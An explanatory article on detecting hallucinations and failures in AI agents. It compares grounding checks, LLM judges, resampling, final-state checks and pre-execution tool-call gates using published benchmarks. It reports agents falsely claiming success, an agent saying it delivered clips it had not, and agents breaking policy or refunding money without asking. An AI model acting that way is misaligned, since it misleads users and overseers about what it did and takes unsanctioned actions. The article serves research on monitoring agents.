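
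Groundedness checks cannot detect errors in the supplied text. If the faulty database returns $48 and the agent repeats it, the text entails the claim and the message passes. The checks also can't use anything the developer leaves out. Amazon's version for its Bedrock service needs a reference source and the user's query, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, and its Classic tier does not support conversations. Caylent, a cloud consultancy, found that Bedrock's grounding scores became less reliable as a conversation went on, because the service evaluates each turn separately.

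### Marking the unsupported words

A token-level classifier needs the same inputs but labels the answer word by word. (A token is a word or part of one.) HaluGate, from the vLLM project, which makes software for running language models, shows how such a classifier fits into a live system. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* (2025) uses the example of a user who asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A tool correctly returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 meters, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 meters tall. Three small models handle the request:

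1. The Sentinel reads the user's prompt and predicts whether the answer will need fact-checking. Requests for poems, opinions or help with code skip the remaining stages. It was right on 96.4% of its validation prompts and takes about 12 milliseconds.
2. The Detector reads the tool result, the question and the answer together. It marks each answer token that it scores as unsupported with a confidence of at least 0.8, and joins neighboring tokens into spans. Here the spans are "1950" and "500 meters".
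3. The Explainer tests each span for entailment. If the tool result contradicts the span, HaluGate reports an error. If the result neither supports nor contradicts it, HaluGate reports that it can't verify the span. If the result supports the span after all, HaluGate drops the flag.

The operator chooses whether a flag blocks the answer, adds a warning or only goes into a log. When no tool result is available, HaluGate labels the answer as unverified.

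All of this runs on an ordinary processor, without a call to a large model. According to vLLM, the delay is typically 76 milliseconds and 162 in slow cases, compared with the five to thirty seconds a model usually takes to write its answer. But the delay grows with the length of the tool results, and detection alone takes about 365 milliseconds for 16,000 tokens.

HaluGate's accuracy is less impressive than its speed. On its own, the token-level Detector has an F1 of 59% for hallucinated content. vLLM reports that the Detector misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that about a third of its flags are false. The Explainer can remove false flags, but it only checks spans the Detector has marked, so it can't recover the hallucinations the Detector missed. vLLM gives no score for the stages together.

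The Sentinel can also cause misses. Its developers trained it with trivia questions and similar prompts as examples to check, and with creative writing, code and opinions as examples to skip. A customer message such as "My kettle is faulty and I want my money back" resembles neither group. If the Sentinel classes it as non-factual, the reply goes unchecked.

HaluGate's Detector follows the design of LettuceDetect, an open-source classifier trained on RAGTruth, an older collection of labelled answers. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's question-answering portion, but between 0.61 and 0.77 on three other datasets. Tool output may be harder still. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) notes that researchers usually test such detectors on ordinary documents, although systems increasingly answer from code, tables and tool output.

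### Asking a second model for a grade

An LLM judge needs no special training. The developer gives it the source text, the question, the answer and a rubric that describes what each grade means. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compares several such judges. One uses a general prompt that tells the model to rate its confidence in the answer from 1 to 5. Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, used a more detailed rubric for medical questions. An answer scored 1 if it contradicted the passage or fabricated information, and 5 if it reflected the evidence exactly. Patronus AI's Lynx explains its reasoning and then returns PASS or FAIL.

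The rubric also determines what counts as a failure, so switching judges can change what a flag means. Under Lynx's prompt, an answer fails if it contradicts the document or adds to it. The definition in *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, the source code for one of Microsoft's judges, also covers leaving out critical details. If the refund agent correctly confirmed the refund but didn't mention the amount, the message would pass under Lynx's rules but might fail under Microsoft's.

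A judge usually takes one model call per answer. vLLM, which was promoting HaluGate as the alternative, estimates that a GPT-4 call takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents, although newer models have different prices. It also notes that judges can favor longer answers or text in their own style, and can give different verdicts on the same input. Like a groundedness check, a judge can use only what the developer puts in its prompt.

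Labelled examples can make a judge much more accurate. Tamber and colleagues showed judges nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the hallucinations. On FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen because detectors disagreed about them, the best judge's balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. This method is useful for comparing models on a fixed set of articles, but a live refund agent handles a new order each time, so nobody will have labelled nine earlier answers about it.

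Training on labelled answers is more practical. In *SIRIN* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.76 on RAGTruth's questions as an untrained judge and 0.94 after training. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.89 without training. Qwen3-4B was trained on the same collection it was tested on, so its advantage may not carry over to a company's own traffic.

### Asking the same question again

Resampling means having the model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness, and measuring how much the answers disagree, which requires no source text for comparison. The reasoning is that a model that makes up a detail will often make up a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors confabulations.

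Different wording shouldn't count as disagreement. "It cost $84" and "The price was $84" mean the same thing, so the method first groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose the refund agent answers ten times. Seven answers give the price as $84, two as $94 and one as $48. Then

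$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

$H$ ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, when all ten differ. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides $H$ by this maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples are comparable, which makes the refund score about 0.35. This version only counts answers, so it works with models that provide only text. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them.

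The method can group answers incorrectly. In the experiments, one model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. The answers were compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and predicted a confabulation.

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the overhead of resampling at five to ten times the computation needed for a single answer. The entailment tests add more, since comparing ten answers in both directions takes 90 tests if they all differ. Longer answers need more computation still, because Farquhar and colleagues first split them into claims, write questions that each claim could answer, and then have the model answer each question three more times. Less demanding versions estimate the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer, but the operator needs access to that activity.

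Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 to 0.70 for the alternatives. But Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages, because the models made too few mistakes with them. Semantic entropy does much worse when the model has the source. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, drawing five samples per question. On RAG answers, semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words in a single answer, did better for all four models, at 0.62 to 0.74, and took far less computation.

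This check mainly misses errors that the model repeats. If the lookup wrongly returned $48, all ten answers will probably give $48 and the entropy will be zero, because resampling the final message doesn't run the lookup again. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares the original answer with fresh samples, has the same limitation.

### How the methods compare on supplied documents

RAGTruth was a standard test of hallucination detectors for several years, but its labels were incomplete, so detectors lost points for correct flags. Yu and colleagues report that when researchers relabelled 408 of its answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865.

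*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied passages, which average 9,300 characters. Two to six people labelled each sentence, and 35% of the answers contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues ran their own comparison, which included Vectara's commercial service, on the 408 relabelled answers (RAGTruth++) and on RAGTruth-Enhance, a set of 2,675 answers that they relabelled.

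| Test set | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ | Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | 60.1% | 82.1% |
| TRIVIA+ | SelfCheckGPT with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 62.9% | 72.8% |
| TRIVIA+ | Mistral 7B trained as a detector | 58.1% | 77.2% |
| RAGTruth++ | Vectara | 100.0% | 26.9% |
| RAGTruth++ | LettuceDetect | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| RAGTruth++ | RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Vectara | 89.4% | 60.8% |
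| RAGTruth-Enhance | LettuceDetect | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | RT4CHART | 78.1% | 92.0% |

On TRIVIA+, the plain judge did as well as methods that needed training or repeated sampling. It caught about four in five hallucinated answers, but judging by its precision and recall, it also flagged about 29% of the answers that weren't hallucinated. A shop that blocked every flagged message would therefore hold back many correct replies.

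Vectara and LettuceDetect raised few false alarms but missed many more hallucinations. RT4CHART had the best balance, although its developers ran the test. They also used a language model to pick out the RAGTruth-Enhance labels that needed review, which may have favored a detector that relies on an LLM judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 as the judge raised recall on RAGTruth-Enhance to 99.2% but lowered precision to 66.3%.

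Precision and recall also depend on where the tester sets the threshold. On RAGTruth's original question-answering labels, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave SelfCheckGPT its best F1. With Claude, the method then had 91.9% recall and 21.3% precision. Yu and colleagues used a different variant with a threshold of 0.5 on RAGTruth-Enhance, and got 16.7% recall and 100% precision. The labels and the mix of tasks also differed, so the threshold isn't the only cause of the gap. Still, either result alone would give a buyer a misleading idea of the method.

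Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested did worse on longer passages. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on passages under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the trained Mistral model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. *PHANTOM*, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents, also found that models without special training had severe difficulty. Detectors did much better on HaluEval, an older set in which researchers had told a model to write false answers. The trained Mistral model reached an F1 of 0.996 there, so a high score on deliberately written hallucinations is little evidence of how well a detector will catch natural ones.

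### Tests of commercial services

Independent tests of commercial checkers are scarce. Sardana's test covers Lynx, Prometheus, HHEM, a GPT-4o mini judge and Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which combines self-grading, resampling and token probabilities. TLM was best or among the best on all six data sets, but the study's code is in Cleanlab's repository. Sardana left out Lynx's results on four of the sets because Lynx had trained on them, and Lynx did not lead on either of the other two. The ranking of the other checkers changed with the subject. On questions that required counting or arithmetic, only TLM and the GPT-4o mini judge were much use.

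The broadest comparison comes from Blue Guardrails, a competitor. Its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* used 483 answers to questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centers. Seven language models wrote the answers from official medical documents, and people marked the hallucinations. Bedrock's check classified 62.3% of the answers correctly, RAGAS (an open-source claim checker, here using GPT-5.2) 62.0%, and Vectara 53.6%. Flagging nothing would score about 55%, which is a fairer baseline than the 45% or so that Blue Guardrails gives for flagging everything. Azure's service could not process source texts longer than 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails tested it on only 294 of the answers.

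Blue Guardrails' own product scored 94.4%, but companies that run such tests tend to come first in them. Quotient AI's detector came first among seven in its own benchmark, *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025), and Guardrails AI's tools came first in its own *AI Guardrails Index*. The scores that these companies give other firms' products are somewhat more informative, though a company has little reason to find the best settings for a rival's product.

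Shelf, which sells knowledge-management software, tested Azure's service on answers it had altered to make them wrong. The service had a precision of 72.7% and a recall of 35.2%, so it missed nearly two in three of the wrong answers. *AI Hallucination Detection Tools* (Ermut, 2026) reports much higher figures for checkers from Weights & Biases and Arize, with accuracies of 91% and 90%. That test used only 100 factual questions and answers, and half of the answers were hallucinated. The difficulty of the material probably explains more of the gap between these results and Blue Guardrails' than the quality of the products does.

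Most of these comparisons used judges from 2024 or 2025, and stronger models may well do better. But a newer model doesn't guarantee a good checker. RAGAS reached only 62.0% with GPT-5.2, and it averages over an answer's claims however good the judge is.

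## Why do checks on the final answer miss agent failures?

The checkers described so far make mistakes even on ordinary documents. But a checker that never misjudged a sentence would still miss many agent failures, because the evidence of what went wrong is often somewhere other than the answer. There are five ways this can happen:

- The check has only the answer, without the record of the run.
- A tool returned bad data, so the answer is wrong but agrees with the evidence.
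- Success depends on the contents of a database, which the text doesn't show.
- The result is right, but the agent broke a rule or skipped a step to get it.
- The agent has already done the damage by the time it writes its answer.

### The check may have only the answer

In the chiller run from Badave and colleagues described earlier, the user asked about Chiller 6's condenser water flow at the MAIN site in the week of April 27, 2020. The anomaly detector returned an empty string, but the summarizing agent answered that there were anomalies in the flow that week.

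The answer names the right chiller, sensor, week and site, so a judge that reads only the question and the answer has no reason to reject it. Even an answer key might not reveal that the agent guessed, because the guess would match the key if the flow really was abnormal that week.

A groundedness check would catch this failure if the developer gave it the tool results. These are a file path, a list of sensors and an empty string, which neither support nor contradict a claim about anomalies. HaluGate, for example, reports such claims as unverifiable instead of wrong, so an operator who blocks only contradictions would let the answer through. A few lines of ordinary code would catch the failure sooner and with less computation, by stopping the run when the anomaly detector returns nothing.

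This is the easiest of the five problems to fix, since the developer only has to pass along a record that already exists. The main drawback is that tool results can be long, and the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested all did worse on longer passages.

### The answer can agree with bad data

More evidence doesn't help when the evidence itself is wrong. In one task that Kaynar and colleagues built, the agent had to report total revenue. The correct figure was $48,750, but the tool returned only half of the rows, with no error. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

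A groundedness check would compare this answer with the rows the agent received, which add up to $32,000. Code that recalculated the total from those rows would get the same number. The false part of the answer is "across all rows", and nothing in the run shows that other rows exist.

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor combines a supervising model with code that checks the final answer, rejecting it if its main values appear in no tool result or if a recalculated total doesn't match. On runs with partial data, the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With the code checks alone, the rate was 40.7%, no better than without a monitor. The supervising model starts only after an error appears, and a truncated result doesn't produce one, so the monitor never acted in 224 of 324 runs.

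To catch the incorrect $32,000 figure, a check has to query the source database. It could compare the number of rows in the table with the number the tool returned, or have the database calculate the total. Either check would have to happen where the tool's result enters the run, or at least use information other than that result.

### The text doesn't show whether the task succeeded

The final text is what the agent tells the user when it stops. The final state is what the databases, files and accounts contain at that point.

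*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often the two disagree. Most of its data come from 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The benchmark's code compares each run's final state with the correct one, and 1,730 runs failed this test.

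Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's closing message, counting words such as "successfully" or "has been" as a claim of completion and phrases such as "I cannot" as an admission of failure. That gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. False successes made up about 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail ones. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to produce arguments that the action must have worked.

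In telecom the share was only 3%. The simulated customer there can check the state of the system independently, which may discourage false claims. But Advani had only one domain of this kind, with 15 false successes, so some other feature of the telecom tasks could be responsible.

A failed run counts as a false success if the closing message claims completion, even if that claim is true. For example, an agent that refunded $84 to the wrong card could truthfully say that it had processed the refund, and the run would still count as one. A human reviewer agreed with the wording rules on 91.5% of 200 failures, but the reviewer, like the rules, was classifying how the agent closed the conversation.

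Advani's second data set, from AppWorld, does not depend on wording. AppWorld gives coding agents chores in simulated email, payment and music apps, and the agents write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Advani used two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and counted only failed runs that ended with a status. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of these 1,879 runs. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

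Current models also claim success falsely, at rates that vary widely with the setting. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had agents control robot arms and scored each attempt by its physical outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 70.9%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another set of robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra made false claims in 15.0% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2%. CodeActionBench tells agents to file a report when they can't proceed, with a field for whether the task succeeded, which may make it easier to admit failure. But RUIBench's agents could also give up, so this explains at most part of the difference.

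### What the judges seem to rely on

Advani then tested whether five LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) could tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. The judges could generally read the whole run, which gave them more information than a check on the final answer would. Advani tried five kinds of prompt, including one with a checklist and one with the closing message removed.

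The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, had an AUROC of 0.640. When Advani also gave judges the benchmark's own task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken, Sonnet scored 0.632. A judge with this list can compare it with the tool calls, so a lack of information doesn't explain the poor result.

Advani argues that the judges miss failures because they treat confident language as evidence of success. On failed runs, three of the judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent closed confidently than when it admitted failure. Removing the closing message also helped four of the five judges, though mostly by small amounts. This is reasonable evidence that wording influences the verdict, but none of these judges is a leading model now, and a stronger one might rely on wording less.

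The AppWorld result is much weaker evidence. The judges read a list of the agent's calls without their results, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Every run in the comparison had failed, but some were marked "success" and others "fail". The judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task. Advani suggests that they took a long list of calls as a sign of a finished task, but a judge that correctly answered no for every run would score 0.5.

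### Would the word-frequency detectors work in a new domain?

Advani's much simpler alternative to a judge counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to those that are rare across runs, and trains a small classifier on the counts. On tau2-bench tasks outside the training data, the classifier separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83. On AppWorld, where it used counts of the agent's calls instead of words, the AUROC was 0.95.

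The 0.95 is less useful than it looks because, like the AppWorld test of the judges, it measures how well failed runs marked "success" can be separated from failed runs marked "fail". An operator can do that by reading the status field. The operator needs to know which runs marked "success" really succeeded, and the AppWorld data used here can't test that because they contain no real successes.

The detector's score of 0.83 measures the right thing, but it may be somewhat too high. Advani selected false successes that had confident closings, while a real success can end in other ways, such as a correct refusal. That difference alone could raise the detector's score. Removing the 30 most telling words and phrases lowered AUROC by only 0.001, so the detector doesn't depend on a few giveaway phrases. But Advani ran that check on a random split, in which runs of the same task can appear in both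 the training and test data, so the detector could have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

Advani also reports that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. When each flags 10% of runs, the detector's recall is 72% and its precision 50%, while the judge's recall is 13% and its precision 58%. These figures can't describe the same set of runs, because with an equal number of flags, higher precision means higher recall. The share of false successes in each set follows from

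$$\text{base rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

This gives a false-success rate of about 7% for the detector's runs and 45% for the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the share of false successes. The detector still does better, at 0.83 against 0.64, but by a smaller margin than in the headline result.

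The detector works well on new models but poorly on new domains. When Advani left one model family out of the training data, the average AUROC on that family was still 0.91. When the detector was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the classifier. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.83, but the same examples lowered a more complex classifier's AUROC to near chance.

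A company would therefore need to check its databases to find 50 to 100 of its own false successes before it could use the detector with much confidence. After that, the detector takes only about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. It could help staff decide which runs to look at first, but half of its flags were wrong at the 10% setting, so it shouldn't block anything on its own.

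### A correct result can hide a broken rule

A refund agent that skips the eligibility check can still pay the right amount and send a truthful message, so inspecting the payment and the message won't reveal the skipped check.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for violations in runs that had passed tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They gave a GPT-5 judge the company policy, the correct outcome and the full transcript of each run. The judge found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the passing runs, depending on the model and domain. They then read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed violations in 124.

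Those percentages include much more than forbidden actions. Forbidden actions, improper decisions and missing checks made up 24% to 35% of each model's violations in the airline runs. Most of the rest were false statements about policy or data, and some were promises the agent didn't keep.

A text check should find false statements more easily, but many of them are not in the last message. In one case, a customer claimed to be a Gold member, and the account lookup showed a regular membership. The agent transferred her to a human colleague, called her a "Gold member" in the summary it passed to the transfer tool, and told her only that it was transferring her. The database was unchanged and the last message was true, so the run got full marks. In another case, the agent told the customer that an 11 PM flight left at 5 PM, then booked the correct flight. Comparing every message with the tool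 results could catch the wrong time.

Not every broken rule matters much. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) also found 723 violations in tau2-bench runs with perfect scores. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which broke the instructions but did no obvious harm. In another 11, the agent did sums without the required calculator.

For rules that do matter, ordinary code can be more reliable than a judge. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked tool calls and server logs against 125 forbidden-action rules covering 86 tasks. In runs by five models, the rules found 27 safety violations. An LLM judge missed 12 of them, even though it had every tool call and the source code of the rules. When it was also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs. Across 14 models, it missed 37 of 96 violations.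 The rules couldn't miss any because they defined what counted as a violation. Still, the judge often failed to apply the rules to the evidence when it had both, much like Advani's judges with the list of expected actions.

### The action may already have happened

Suppose the refund agent sends a customer $94 instead of $84, then writes a message confirming the $94. A groundedness check that has the order details can flag the amount, and the shop can hold the message back. But the refund tool has already sent the money.

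The same thing happened in one of Cao and colleagues' airline runs. A customer wanted her refund as a travel certificate, but the system rejected that option. The agent then refunded $2,580 to a gift card without asking her, and the money had moved before the agent wrote its next message. This was harmless only because the card was the original payment method and the benchmark expected the refund to go there.

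When a check runs matters only if the agent's actions change something. An agent that adds up revenue does no damage until someone reads the total, so a check just before delivery is early enough. Even a better check on the final answer can't prevent payments, deletions or messages to other people, because it runs after them. A late flag on a payment can still help staff reverse the transaction, which may be possible, or at least correct the customer's account.

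### Many errors do reach the answer

Answer checks are still useful despite these problems. Badave and colleagues' human reviewers traced about 29% of hallucinations to the agent's response. Errors from earlier steps can also end up there, so a reader could probably find more than 29% in the answer. A text check can catch the Chiller 6 error if it has the right inputs.

False reports of success may also be a less important cause of failure than Advani's percentages suggest. Ye and colleagues classified 648 cases in which a model failed all three attempts at a task. In only 2.5% of them had the agent reported an action it never took, which they call "hallucinated success". More often, the agent hadn't read the data available to it (21.9%) or had given a tool a wrong value (17.6%).

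Much of the gap comes from definitions. Ye and colleagues gave each case a single cause, whereas Advani looked at how the agent closed the conversation. If an agent emails the wrong person and reports the message as sent, Ye's team would call it a wrong value and Advani would call it a false success. In a further 14.2% of Ye and colleagues' cases, the agent declared a task complete without attempting required steps. These would often be false successes by Advani's rules. So invented actions are a fairly rare cause of failure, but agents that fail for other reasons often sound as if they have succeeded.

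### Checking the final state instead

A check on the final state also happens at the end of a run, but it is much stronger than a check on the text when the task is to change something. It looks for the refund in the payment system, whatever the agent wrote. The two checks would treat the shop's failures and the earlier examples differently:

| Failure | Answer checked against tool results | Final state checked |
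|---|---|---|
| Chiller 6: anomalies reported after an empty result | Unsupported claim | Nothing to find |
| Revenue added up from half the rows | Passes | Nothing to find |
| Refund tool reports success but pays nothing | Passes | Caught |
| $94 refunded instead of $84 | Caught after payment | Caught after payment |
| $84 refunded without the eligibility check | Passes | Passes |

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two LLM judges, though on harmful actions instead of hallucinations. The transcript judge read the transcript and the agent's final message. The state judge had no transcript but could inspect the files, accounts and other data the agent left behind. Of 127 real harms, both judges caught 66, only the state judge caught 33, only the transcript judge caught 10, and neither caught 18. The state judge found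 78% of the harms, the transcript judge 60%, and the two together 86%, so a transcript is still worth reading when the state is available.

A robot's final state is often visible. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge the last camera frames from attempts that the agent had wrongly declared complete. The judge recognized 70.2% of Claude Opus 5.5's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. In most cases, then, the frames already showed the failure when the agent claimed to have finished.

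A state check only works if someone has correctly specified the right final state, and even benchmarks get this wrong. In another of Cao and colleagues' cases, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the rules didn't let her cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new flight for $186. She accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book it. The run got full marks because the database was unchanged, and booking the new flight would have scored zero. A live shop has no specified correct state to compare against. It can check that a refund the agent reported was made, but not whether the customer should have received it.

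The final state also doesn't show whether an agent made a false statement that later became true. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an approved route. In both, the agent first tried a route without getting permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. In one run the agent apologized for the error, while in the other it told the user it had delivered the clips. Both agents later got permission and delivered the clips, and the state check gave both runs a full score.

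## Can a bad tool call be caught before it runs?

The harness carries out every tool call, so it can check a refund request before any money moves. Engineers often call this check a gate. The gate can let the call through, return it to the model with an error, or send it to a person to decide.

### What ordinary code can check

Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of its name and inputs. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) lists three tests that code can run against the schema: the tool must exist, the call must use the defined arguments and include all the required ones, and each value must have the right data type. A schema can also limit an argument to a range or a list of allowed values. In *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026), a call that fails such tests goes to a repair step with a list of its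 errors, and the repaired call must pass the same tests before it runs.

Even a basic check that the tool exists can matter. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test in which a benchmark withheld the order-placing tool from xLAM-2-8b, a small model trained for tool use, and the user then asked to buy shares. The model called the missing tool anyway, with correct arguments. When the benchmark restored the tool a turn later, the model called it again and created a duplicate order. Of 78 audited failures with a withheld tool, 92.3% followed this pattern.

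Suppose the shop's refund tool requires an order number and an amount between $0 and $500, and the agent calls it with order number 4417 and $94. The tool exists, both arguments are there, and 94 is a number in the allowed range. The call passes every test even though it overpays the customer by $10.

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes of 18 open models on 750 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. For the four largest models, with 70 billion parameters each, between 41% and 57% of the wrong calls either contained a plausible but incorrect value or used a tool when none was needed. A schema check would miss most of these. The other wrong calls had broken syntax, missing arguments, wrong data types or invented names, all of which code can catch.

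Developers can also force the model's output to fit the schema as it writes, but a call that fits the schema can still be wrong. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that where Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls, the constraint changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

Code can catch more bad calls if it has access to the shop's records as well as the schema. It could compare the requested amount with the price of order 4417 and stop the $94 refund. But someone has to write such a rule for every tool, and a wrong call may not break any of them. If the customer had bought two $84 kettles, a refund on the wrong one would pass the price check.

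*Gecko* (2026) uses a language model to check rules that are harder to write as code, such as whether an interest rate is plausible. The model is prompted to accept a value when in doubt. It also receives only the call and the schema, so it would have no basis for rejecting $94.

### Reading activations while the model writes

As a language model writes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These activations can contain information that doesn't appear in the text. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, describe a detector from Amazon that uses them to judge a tool call before it runs. They define five types of error:

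- Function selection: the tool doesn't exist.
- Function appropriateness: the tool exists but doesn't suit the request.
- Parameter: an argument is not valid for the tool.
- Completeness: a required argument is missing.
- Tool bypass: the model writes a result itself instead of calling the tool.

Code can already catch a nonexistent tool or a missing argument, so the detector is most useful for unsuitable tools and wrong values.

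It takes activations from the model's final layer at three places in the call: the first token of the tool's name, the arguments, and the closing bracket. The arguments usually cover several tokens, so it averages them. The combined input is

$$z = h_{\text{func}} \;\Big\|\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in \text{args}} h_t \;\Big\|\; h_{\text{end}}$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $k$ is the number of argument tokens, and $\|$ means joining the lists end to end. A small neural network with 512 hidden units then calculates the probability that the call is wrong:

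$$p = \sigma\big(w_2^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

Training sets the weights $W_1$ and $w_2$ and the offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number $p$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the harness can block the call, ask the user, switch to a fallback or prompt the model again.

The model computes these activations anyway, so the check adds very little time. But the formula needs a call's name, arguments and closing bracket, so it can't detect a tool bypass, where the model never writes a call.

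Healy and colleagues tested the detector on three open models, using requests from Glaive, a public collection of tool-calling conversations. The requests covered everyday arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping. The researchers collected 2,411 calls per model and labelled a call as hallucinated if its tool or arguments differed from Glaive's reference call. The detector's accuracy was 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.74 for Qwen-7B and 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B.

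The Qwen figure is worse than it looks, because 1,667 of the 2,000 Qwen calls in the detailed results were sound, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 83% of the time. The same baseline is 76% for GPT-OSS and 57% for Llama, and the detector beat it for both.

### A comparison on unequal terms

Healy and colleagues compared their detector with resampling, which here means asking the agent for the same call three times and checking whether the tool and arguments agree. In their main comparison, resampling has a precision of 0.99 to 1.0 and an accuracy of about 0.94. The detector seems to have higher recall than resampling for GPT-OSS (0.86 against 0.79) and Qwen (0.74 against 0.45), while both have a recall of 0.73 for Llama.

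The caption presents all of these as results for hallucinated calls. For the detector, however, they are averages over hallucinated and sound calls, weighted by how many there were of each. Since most calls were sound, the averages mainly reflect how well it recognized those. The paper's detailed results allow a fairer comparison, on hallucinated calls alone:

| Model | Detector precision | Detector recall | Resampling precision | Resampling recall |
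|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

Resampling therefore found more of the bad calls than the detector did for two of the three models. The detector found more for Qwen, but about two-thirds of its flags for that model were false.

The resampling figures have a problem too. A method that raises no false alarms has an accuracy of

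$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - b\,(1 - r)$$

where $b$ is the share of calls that are wrong and $r$ is recall. In the detector's results for Llama, 43% of calls were wrong. With a recall of 0.73, resampling should then have an accuracy of about 0.89, but the paper gives 0.935. That would require only 24% of calls to be wrong, which happens to be the share for GPT-OSS. The Qwen figures don't fit either. Healy and colleagues probably scored the two methods on different sets of calls for these models, so even the corrected table is only a rough guide.

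The detector's own scores may also be too high. Its results cover all 2,411 calls for GPT-OSS and Llama, although the planned test split of 20% would contain about 482. If the results include calls used in training, the detector would do worse on new calls.

Another inconsistency is that the input sizes in the paper fit a single list of activations, not three joined together. This probably matters less, because accuracy stayed between 0.739 and 0.746 when the researchers tried ten ways of summarizing the activations for Qwen.

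### Later tests of the same idea

Other teams have found that activations do contain a useful signal. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the three-position detector and tested it on wrong arguments that Qwen3-4B had produced itself. The rebuilt detector had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.886 for their own detector, which reads 330 individual neurons. Yeats and colleagues trained simpler detectors for each model and usually got an AUROC above 0.80. The middle and late layers worked best, so the final layer may be the wrong one to read.

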